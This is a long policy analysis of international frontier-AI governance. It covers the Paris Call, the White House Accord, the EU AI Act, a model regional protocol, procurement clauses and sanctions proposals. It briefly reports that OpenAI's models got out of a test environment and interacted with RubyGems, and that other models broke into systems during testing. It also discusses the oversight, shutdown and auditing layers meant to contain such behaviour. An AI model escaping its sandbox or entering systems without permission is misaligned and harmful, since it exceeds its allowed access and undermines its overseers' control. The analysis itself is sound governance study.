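An early report, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. Five of the nine governments had also signed the September Call. The Paris text added France, Japan and Britain, three of the most technically capable states missing from the September Call.

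The United States and China did not join, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google's absence is awkward for Britain, which signed the text and hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind.

The table lists the main clauses and how firmly the signatories worded them.

| Subject | Who accepts it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | Commitment to establish one, without a date |
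| Publishing evaluation findings | Everyone | Agreement to publish "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Everyone | Commitment to ensure "strict compliance" |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | Recognition that laws should make it clear |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commitment to disclose them |
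| Independent evaluation of models | Developers | Commitment to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutting models down | Developers | Commitment, for operations within their control |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | Acknowledgement of the risk |
| Internal governance | Developers | Commitment to work on a clear structure |
| Incident reporting and early warning | Everyone | General commitment, then recognition of the value of improving existing arrangements |
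| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commitment to offer them |

The shutdown clause places the firmest obligation on companies. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, so it covers activities that a regional inspector could not see. The only limit is that the company must control the model, so the clause does not cover published weights.

The evaluation clause is much weaker. Besides the words in the table, it requires developers only to act in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows outsiders little access today could argue that it need not change. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Macron had said that participants in the Paris talks backed a more ambitious measure, independent public assessments of advanced models.

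The clause on national standards could be the most useful to a region. The signatories promise strict compliance, under the oversight of "competent national authorities" and with independent evaluation. They don't specify whether these are the authorities where a company is based or where it sells. If Norway and Kenya adopted a common standard, they could reasonably ask OpenAI to honour its signature by meeting it. OpenAI could reply that it had meant only standards that already bind it. A protocol should specify which countries' standards apply.

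The signatories agree that rapid incident alerts are essential but set no time limit for them. They also mention "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits nobody to creating one. The governments' promise on whistleblowers is firmer and may be more useful, because outsiders depend heavily on leaks to learn about unreleased models.

Nothing in the text protects a particular country. The signatories don't promise to leave anyone's systems alone or to keep supplying a model, and they don't set up a body to hear complaints. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the document lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. That criticism is fair. Neither these signatories nor those of the September Call offered to sign anything binding later.

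### The White House Accord and the Seoul commitments

Six weeks before the Paris meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

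1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. However, the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

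It has since gained deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

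The Accord's signatories include Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign in Paris. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. The Accord treats outside checks as a standard layer of oversight, not as something to use only when suitable. But the auditor examines whether a company's controls work and reports to that company's board, and foreign governments have no right to see the result.

Companies had made such promises before. Fifteen gave voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) covers the last eight. In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, the Chinese company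 now called Z.ai.

At Seoul the companies promised to define which severe risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their limits. About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by the deadline or soon afterwards, and the others faced no penalty.

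The promises about conduct have been harder to judge, because each company wrote its own limits and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published full safety information. Google said it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

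The Seoul experience suggests companies are more likely to deliver a specific document by a specific date than to observe a limit they interpret themselves. By that standard, the Accord's new deadlines improve on the Paris text.

### Can a region get anything new?

The table compares the five candidate promises with what some or all of the leading American companies have already accepted.

| Promise | What companies have accepted | What a region could add |
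|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Outside audits under the Accord, and voluntary testing by the US government | Results that members can read, and tests in their own languages |
| Notice of incidents | Reports to California, and a general pledge in Paris | Direct notice to the affected country by a deadline |
| No attacks on members' systems | Controls under the Accord against unintended hacking | A duty owed to the country whose systems a model enters, and a separate promise from states |
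| Continued access | No commitment in the Accord or the Paris text | A notice period before withdrawal |
| Ability to shut down | A firm pledge in Paris from OpenAI and Anthropic | Proof that the mechanism works, and more signatories |

Continued access is the only wholly new item and the only one a company can't guarantee alone. Otherwise, a region would mainly ask companies to share information they already produce and to become legally bound by duties they have so far accepted voluntarily. The nuclear protocols likewise turned earlier political promises into law.

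A company would lose little by giving a regional office the same summary it gives its own auditor or government, with trade secrets removed. It is much less likely to agree to stricter limits on training than it accepts at home, because those limits would affect its business everywhere. If drafters ask for both, the company might refuse to provide the summary as well.

### A model protocol

The draft below assumes that a group of states has already adopted a treaty and set up a small office to run it. Members would define frontier models in an annex and review the definition every year.

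> **Article 1: Evaluation.** A signatory company shall not supply a new frontier model to public bodies in a member state until an evaluator on the members' list has tested it and the company has sent the office a summary of the results. If the evaluator has not finished within 30 days of receiving access, the company may supply the model. **Article 2: Incidents.** A signatory company shall notify the office within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered a system in a member state without permission or caused serious harm there. This duty includes incidents during training, testing and internal use. Giving notice is not an admission of liability. **Article 3: Members' systems.** A signatory state shall not disrupt hospitals, power supplies or water supplies in a member state by cyberattack. A signatory company shall prevent models under test from entering systems in member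 states without permission. This article does not limit a state's right of self-defence under the UN Charter. **Article 4: Continuity and shutdown.** A signatory company shall give 12 months' notice before it withdraws a model on which an essential public service depends. It shall remain able to stop every copy of its models that it operates, and demonstrate this to an observer once a year. It may suspend a model at once for safety reasons if it explains them to the office within 72 hours. **Article 5: Signature and effect.** This protocol binds each state when that state ratifies it, whether or not others have. A company accepts its duties by signing a contract with the members in the same terms, under which disputes go to binding arbitration. A declaration that narrows a duty has no effect unless the members accept it in writing. Signatories may attend and speak at the members' meetings.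 Any signatory may withdraw on 12 months' notice.

The duties apply only to members' own systems and purchases. A wider claim could cause the kind of stalemate that has left the Bangkok protocol unsigned. Members should also show the draft to companies and outside governments before adopting it.

Article 3 includes a self-defence exception because the nuclear powers would probably insist on one. If members write it themselves, they can keep it from applying to the duties on evaluation and incidents. Article 5 has a rule on declarations because the nuclear powers used declarations to get around the zones' ban on reservations. A government might refuse to sign on those terms, and members would then have to decide whether its signature was worth an exception.

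Article 4 gives safety priority over continuity, so a hospital could lose a model overnight. It also contains no promise from the company's home government to keep allowing exports. Adding one would make the text more valuable to members but would probably end whatever chance there was of an American signature.

Mistral and Cohere would be natural first signatories. They would give up little, just as the Soviet Union and China gave up little in the South Pacific, and could use their signatures to win public contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted part of Article 4 in Paris, so they might follow if the 30-day limit reassured them about launches. Google and Meta have shown less interest in signing agreements with foreign governments and would probably need a commercial reason. Among states, Britain and France could sign Article 3 without waiting for the United States or China,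 and both have cyber forces capable of the attacks it prohibits.

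## Using market access and domestic law

A government can decide which ships may enter its ports or which software its hospitals may buy without anyone else's agreement. New Zealand used this power against nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, and the European Union can now order an AI model off its market. Foreign governments and companies can respond by staying away, so such rules work best on those that would lose something by leaving.

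### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

Under the zone treaties, each member decides whether to admit foreign warships. In July 1984 New Zealand's Labour Party won an election after promising to refuse ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not find out by asking.

Early in 1985 the United States proposed a visit by the destroyer *Buchanan*, which ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear depth charges. Prime Minister David Lange's government refused because it could not be sure that the ship carried none. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut the flow of military intelligence. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

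Parliament wrote the policy into law in June 1987. Nuclear-powered ships may not enter New Zealand's internal waters. The prime minister may approve a visit by any other foreign warship only if satisfied that it will not be carrying nuclear weapons. The prime minister relies on New Zealand's own information and advice, so the visiting navy does not have to declare anything. An AI regulator could use the same approach and refuse any model unless satisfied that someone had examined it properly. A developer that disclosed nothing would then risk losing the sale.

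Because of the ban, New Zealand lost military training, intelligence and easy access to senior American officials for many years. The United States did not impose trade sanctions, although some New Zealand exporters blamed the ban when Australia won a free trade agreement in 2004 and their country did not. New Zealand could bear these losses because it had no hostile neighbour. Estonia would find it much harder to give up American military help.

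The ban immediately changed which ships entered New Zealand's ports, but not the US Navy's policy. Australia and Japan kept admitting American ships without being told what they carried. Even after the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships at the end of the Cold War, no American warship visited New Zealand until the destroyer *Sampson* came in November 2016, with the prime minister's approval under the 1987 law. By then the National Party, which had opposed the ban, had supported it for 26 years. The United States eventually accepted New Zealand's condition, but only once it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

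### What the EU requires of model developers

The European Union can ask for more than New Zealand could because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Each developer must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

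Developers have further duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

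The Act leaves a lot of detail open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to:

- define in advance which risks it will not accept;
- send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report on each model's risks;
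- have independent experts test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

#### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

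Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Google and xAI, which stayed out of the Paris Declaration, accepted the Code's safety chapter. They had a commercial reason to do so, because the law applied to them anyway and signing made compliance easier to prove. But Schwab and colleagues explain that following the Code does not give a company the formal presumption of compliance that an official European technical standard would, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

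#### Enforcement and delay

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

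So far the Commission has mostly requested information, and has not announced a fine or taken a model off the market. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their models' break-ins during testing, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

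A binding duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee that companies will report them. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required OpenAI to report this and that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI did not.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, but a developer could reply that it never intended the test to reach the real world. The Act is a product-safety law, so its strongest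 remedies concern products on sale, and a recall would do little about a model that is not yet on the market.

Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, and the Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The package moved the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The package also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's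 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself.

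### Do strict rules spread to other countries?

If a developer changed its models everywhere to comply with EU rules, countries such as Kenya and Peru would benefit without passing a law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of spread of EU rules the Brussels Effect. Schwab and colleagues set out the case for and against it in AI.

Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's AI rules will spread less than its data protection law did. That law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and running a second, weaker system for other countries made no economic sense. An AI developer that has already paid to build a model can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the EU demands changes to the model itself and specifies them early enough.

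The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to a particular product built on it. Iradukunda (2025) expects signatories to follow the Code everywhere because customising a model for each market would cost too much.

Companies' past conduct gives some support to both arguments. The table includes older cases from outside AI because few AI safety rules have been in force for long.

| Company | Rule or dispute | Response |
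|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | EU data protection law | Offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide |
| Facebook, 2018 | The same law | Moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from Irish to American terms |
| Apple, 2023 | EU law on a common charging port | Changed the iPhone's port worldwide |
| Apple, 2024 | EU law on rival app stores | Allowed them only in the EU, then in Japan after Japan passed its own law |
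| OpenAI, 2023 | Order from Italy's privacy regulator | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks, then returned with new notices and privacy controls |
| Google, 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May and in the EU in July |
| Meta, 2024 | Uncertainty over EU rules | Withheld the Llama models that handle images from users based in the EU |
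| xAI, 2026 | National blocks and investigations over sexualised images of real people | Applied some limits on its Grok chatbot worldwide and others only where such images were illegal |

Apple's two decisions fit the cost argument well. A second charging port would have required separate production lines, so Apple adopted the port Europe required worldwide. It varied an app-store setting by country because that was easy to do. Most controls on an AI model are more like the app-store setting, since a developer can filter requests, limit features or block a country without changing the underlying model. No developer appears to have retrained a frontier model for everyone because European law required it.

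But some safety work can't differ by market when the model is the same. If outside experts test a model for dangerous capabilities before its European launch, they have also tested the model that the company sells in Nairobi. Stronger protection against theft of the weights also helps everyone. Information and legal remedies, however, don't carry over to other markets. The Kenyan government does not receive the report that went to Brussels, and a European recall would leave the model on sale in Kenya.

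A rule can also spread when a company can't tell which customers the rule covers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a June 2026 American order that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Companies can determine which country a customer is in much more easily than the customer's nationality, so a rule on sales in one country would rarely spread this way.

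Meta responded most like the US Navy, keeping its product out of the strict market while supplying everyone else. OpenAI and Google were absent for shorter periods and returned after making changes. These disputes were mostly about privacy, though, and don't show how a developer would react to an expensive safety requirement.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the most encouraging case for smaller countries. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within days of each other in January 2026, and xAI tightened its controls that same week. British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations, so nobody can say how much the two blocks contributed. But they showed that a country with no frontier developer can act quickly when the harm is obvious and its citizens are angry.

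### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

If AI rules mostly don't spread beyond the jurisdictions that make them, it matters what regions without frontier labs have put into their own law. Schwab and colleagues examined this between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers read the statutes, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions and kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it. For each relevant provision, they recorded who had the duty, whether it was binding and what followed from a breach.

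When a complete search found nothing, the researchers counted the absence as a finding. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. A language model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

The study covers four areas, which span the stages of a risk from prediction to harm. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of them. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, perhaps because the paper lists Taiwan as having evaluation provisions in one place and none in another.) In each area, the provisions tend to lack the step that would make them effective.

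| Area | What is usually missing |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with an authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | Most provisions name a kind of test but no passing result |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 56% of prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only three of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

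Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while half the jurisdictions have none of their own. A large number of provisions can also be misleading. Twelve of Britain's 44 are binding, but all twelve come from laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability, even though these are the areas where the harm could be worst. The researchers excluded military and national-security law, which may contain more prohibitions.

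Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given its body power to act on the results. The paper's conclusion that only the EU binds developers to evaluate their models needs qualifying, because elsewhere the paper also counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as binding on developers. Under that article, companies should make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance, which is at most a weak duty.

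South Korea's law also shows that similar laws can differ in which models they cover. Like the EU's, it uses training compute to decide which models need special attention, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. On the estimates given earlier, GPT-5 and Mistral's latest model are both above the European threshold and below the Korean one, so the EU would presume that they pose a systemic risk, while South Korea's special rules would not apply to them.

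Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted much stronger laws that would require developers to assess risks, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

#### How far to trust the results

The researchers read legal texts and did not observe how people apply them, and practice can differ a lot from the text. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Chile's consumer agency only recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI, and chatbots on the country's commercial websites now do. Counting binding provisions therefore understates what some governments achieve, at least with companies that operate locally.

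The study's categories also come partly from the EU's own law, so it is not surprising that the EU fits them best. The jurisdictions were chosen for variety, and the results may not hold for other countries.

Anton Leicht, one of the sceptics the study discusses, argues that outsiders should stop trying to constrain frontier developers through domestic law and concentrate on how people use AI. He considers European enforcement politically fragile and notes that technology rules once spread partly because they drew little attention. The study suggests that most of the twenty already do this, since their rules mainly cover buyers, platforms and supervised companies. But a government can't learn from rules on use that a model has broken into someone's computers during a test.

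### What a common clause could add

Suppose an extra safety test costs a developer $50 million, and each of five countries brings it $20 million in profit. If one country requires the test, the developer does better by leaving. If all five require different tests at that price, each test costs more than the profit from that country, so the developer leaves them all. If all five accept the same test, the developer can spend $50 million to keep $100 million in profit. It has to test the model only once, so customers in other countries benefit too.

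The example assumes that the developer can't satisfy the five countries more cheaply by offering a restricted version. It also assumes that only profit matters to the developer, but a company might leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying the rule, much as the United States made an example of New Zealand.

A group would do well to start with a cheap requirement. Incident reporting is a good candidate because half of the jurisdictions in the study have no duty of their own and the leading developers already write such reports for California. Each government could put a clause like this into its purchasing rules:

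> A public body may buy or renew access to a general-purpose AI model only if its developer has agreed to report serious incidents to the national authority within 72 hours of learning of them. A serious incident is one in which any of the developer's models, at any stage including testing, enters a computer system without permission or causes death, serious injury or major disruption to an essential service. If the developer fails to report an incident, the authority may suspend new purchases until the developer reports it. The authority may share reports with its counterparts in other states that have adopted this clause.

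The clause has the four elements that Schwab and colleagues look for in a reporting duty: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. It also avoids the European dispute about testing, because a customer can ask a supplier about anything before signing a contract, while the AI Office has to show that its legal powers extend to a model that isn't on sale. The suspension covers only new purchases, so a hospital would not lose a system it already depends on.

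A small office could combine the reports from Kenya, Norway and Singapore at little cost, and none of the three countries would need its own testing laboratory.

A purchasing rule also has limits. It depends on companies reporting honestly, and OpenAI's silence about RubyGems suggests that some will miss deadlines even when the law is clear. Governments may also find it hard to suspend a supplier whose rivals are no better. Washington might object to the joint approach, as Brookings expects it to object to other collective efforts on AI. The clause should at least treat suppliers from all countries alike, which would make it harder to attack as protectionism.

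EU members would also have to comply with European procurement law, which requires the conditions of a public contract to relate to what the government is buying. Finland or Germany might therefore have to limit the clause to incidents involving the models they use and closely related versions, while Kenya and Singapore could ask about all of a developer's models.

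## Using chips, hosting and joint sanctions

A government can attach conditions to what its country sells as well as to what it buys. Some members of the nuclear-weapon-free zones do this with uranium. The South Pacific treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to another country, even a nuclear power, unless the relevant IAEA safeguards apply. Kazakhstan, which mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, accepted a stricter rule in the Central Asian treaty. It may sell to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country has adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Buyers accept these conditions because they are easy to meet and leave the trade open.

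AI companies also depend on foreign suppliers, and some authors want the supplying countries to use that dependence to slow or stop frontier development. But the most important suppliers are outside the nuclear-weapon-free regions and themselves rely on the United States for a good deal.

### What frontier developers need from abroad

The shares and replacement times in the table are rough estimates. The times assume that a government or company starts at once and has plenty of money.

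| Input | Main suppliers | Who can stop a sale in practice | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | The Netherlands, and the United States through parts | Ten years or more |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan, about 90% | Taiwan, and the United States through software and machinery | Three to five years for one factory, longer to match TSMC's output |
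| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Two South Korean companies, about 80% | South Korea, and the United States through machinery | Two to four years |
| Sites and power for data centres | Mostly the United States, with Norway, the UAE and Malaysia among the alternatives | The host, and the United States through chip licences | One to three years |
| Rare earths and gallium | China, which refines about 90% or more of each | China | Three to ten years, less for buyers with stockpiles |

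Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. The best ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML took roughly twenty years to develop them. Copying its own factories abroad is an easier task for TSMC, but its first advanced plant in Arizona still reached volume production more than four years after the company announced it.

US export controls apply to more than exports from the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that they also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and some purely commercial goods. Brookings notes that the United States also claims authority over some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Washington can use these powers to stop ASML from selling to China, but not to force it to sell to anyone. The Dutch government could in principle refuse to license a machine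 for an American factory, but ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could respond by halting ASML's production.

An embargo would also take time to have an effect. If each year a developer doubles its stock of chips and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve, its effective computing power grows sixfold annually. With an embargo on all new chips, its computing power would still grow threefold a year, so after two years it would have nine times its original computing power instead of 36 times. An embargo on lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines, at least until they needed ASML's engineers and spare parts.

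China has shown that such pressure can work. When it restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, some car factories abroad had to stop production, and the United States eased some of its own export controls in the deals that followed. But China's enormous economy could withstand American retaliation, and few other suppliers' economies could.

The nuclear-weapon-free regions have very little of what the table lists. Malaysia and Singapore package and test chips, and both host data centres. Chile and Peru mine copper, Indonesia mines nickel and tin, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. AI companies use a small share of these metals, so they could outbid other customers in a shortage, and an export ban would mostly hurt cable and battery makers.

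The countries behind September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models have more leverage. They include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for ASML's chipmaking machines. Norway and the UAE have electricity and data center sites that developers want.

### A plan to stop superintelligence with sanctions

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have published the most ambitious plan for using this leverage. They propose an agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assume that neither the United States nor China will cooperate at first. They argue that a middle power's only other option is to side with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty.

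Members would put their own AI work under inspection, using rules such as Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would then put pressure on everyone else in four ways:

1. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research are unacceptable and attach a penalty to each. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
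3. All members would apply each penalty together, so that a target could predict it and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.
4. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right to defend themselves by force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent for trade rules of this kind. Its members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. The MIRI draft has a similar rule. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* would let parties sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to outsiders. It treats equipment more cautiously than chips because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many.

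The authors expect the group to grow because each new member puts those outside at a greater disadvantage. They think one superpower could eventually join to isolate the other, and the last holdout would then have to join too.

The claim to self-defence is the weakest part of the plan, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty gives its members a similar right. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to include an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is much further from an attack than an army massing at a border. The authors reply that AI research is unlike ordinary military preparation, because whoever automates it first may gain a lead that nobody can close, so waiting for an attack would be too late. Even if that is right, a treaty among the members couldn't remove the rights of countries that never signed it,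 and the most likely targets, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons.

#### Could any group reach the starting threshold?

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. This threshold is meant to keep early members from taking on heavy burdens, or provoking a superpower, before the group is large enough to matter.

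The table uses rounded figures for 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates and world population was 8.2 billion. It counts all of Africa, including countries that have not ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba.

| Group | Output | Share | People | Share | Enough to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five nuclear-weapon-free regions | $16.8 trillion | 14% | 3.0 billion | 37% | No |
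| The five regions and the EU | $37.9 trillion | 32% | 3.5 billion | 42% | Yes |
| The 20 countries in the September Call | $18.1 trillion | 15% | 0.5 billion | 6% | No |
| The Call's countries and the rest of the EU | $29.4 trillion | 25% | 0.8 billion | 9% | No |
| The five regions and the Call's countries | $31.6 trillion | 27% | 3.4 billion | 41% | Yes |

The five regions have enough people but fall about $6.6 trillion short on output, a gap that adding Germany and Canada would close. The Call's countries have enough output but too few people. Even with the whole EU, they would need nearly 900 million more. Adding either India or most of the rest of Africa could make up the difference.

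The result for the five regions also depends on how one measures output. If the calculation adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the regions' share rises to roughly 20%, and they might be able to start alone. The drafters should therefore specify the measure, since a group that qualified only on the price-adjusted one would have much less leverage.

Adding the EU to this agreement would be harder than the table makes it look. The EU decides most trade policy for its members, so Germany and the Netherlands could not carry out much of the agreement by themselves. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 members.

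### Would the group hold together?

The United States could work on members separately instead of confronting the whole group, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with the loss of military help. Amadori, who co-wrote the agreement, calls this a good point that the first version did not address, and suggests very heavy penalties for members who leave.

Suppose the embargo costs Canada $20 billion a year, and the United States offers a deal worth another $10 billion if Canada abandons it. Canada would gain $30 billion by leaving, so the penalty for leaving would have to be larger than that to deter it. A government might well refuse to sign an agreement with a penalty that large.

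Amadori's other reply is that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. Leaders would be hard to bribe if they believed that, even in the best case, superintelligence would leave their country at the mercy of the United States. That is probably true, but few governments have shown anything like this conviction.

Individual companies can also violate joint sanctions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. CoCom's members had a common enemy and American leadership, both of which a group trying to restrain the United States would lack.

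#### Who would be hurt first

The agreement's import rule would hurt members immediately. Nearly all frontier models come from countries that would be outside the group, so Norwegian hospitals and Kenyan banks would have to give up the best models before the United States lost anything comparable.

Broader sanctions would also be costly. The American economy is about 26% of the world's, so if a break in trade cost both sides the same number of dollars, a group at the 20% threshold would lose about 1.3 times as large a share of its income as the United States would. That might be bearable on average, but the losses would be very uneven, because Mexico sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States while Kazakhstan sends hardly any.

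The authors answer that acting together spreads the harm from retaliation across all members. This works for losses that governments can share, for example by jointly compensating a member for a lost contract, but Estonia couldn't share the loss of an American security guarantee.

Brookings expects the United States to retaliate even against a much milder project, in which middle powers pooled computing and bought AI systems together. The United States could put conditions on licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use defence ties to discourage participation or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings advises middle powers to prepare by stockpiling chips and making their software easy to move between suppliers. It also advises them not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

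Sanctions could also damage existing arrangements. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, warns that export controls aimed at particular states weaken the international regimes whose rules treat every country alike. The agreement partly avoids this objection because its penalties depend on what a country does, but everyone would know which two countries the drafters had in mind.

#### Leverage that shrinks

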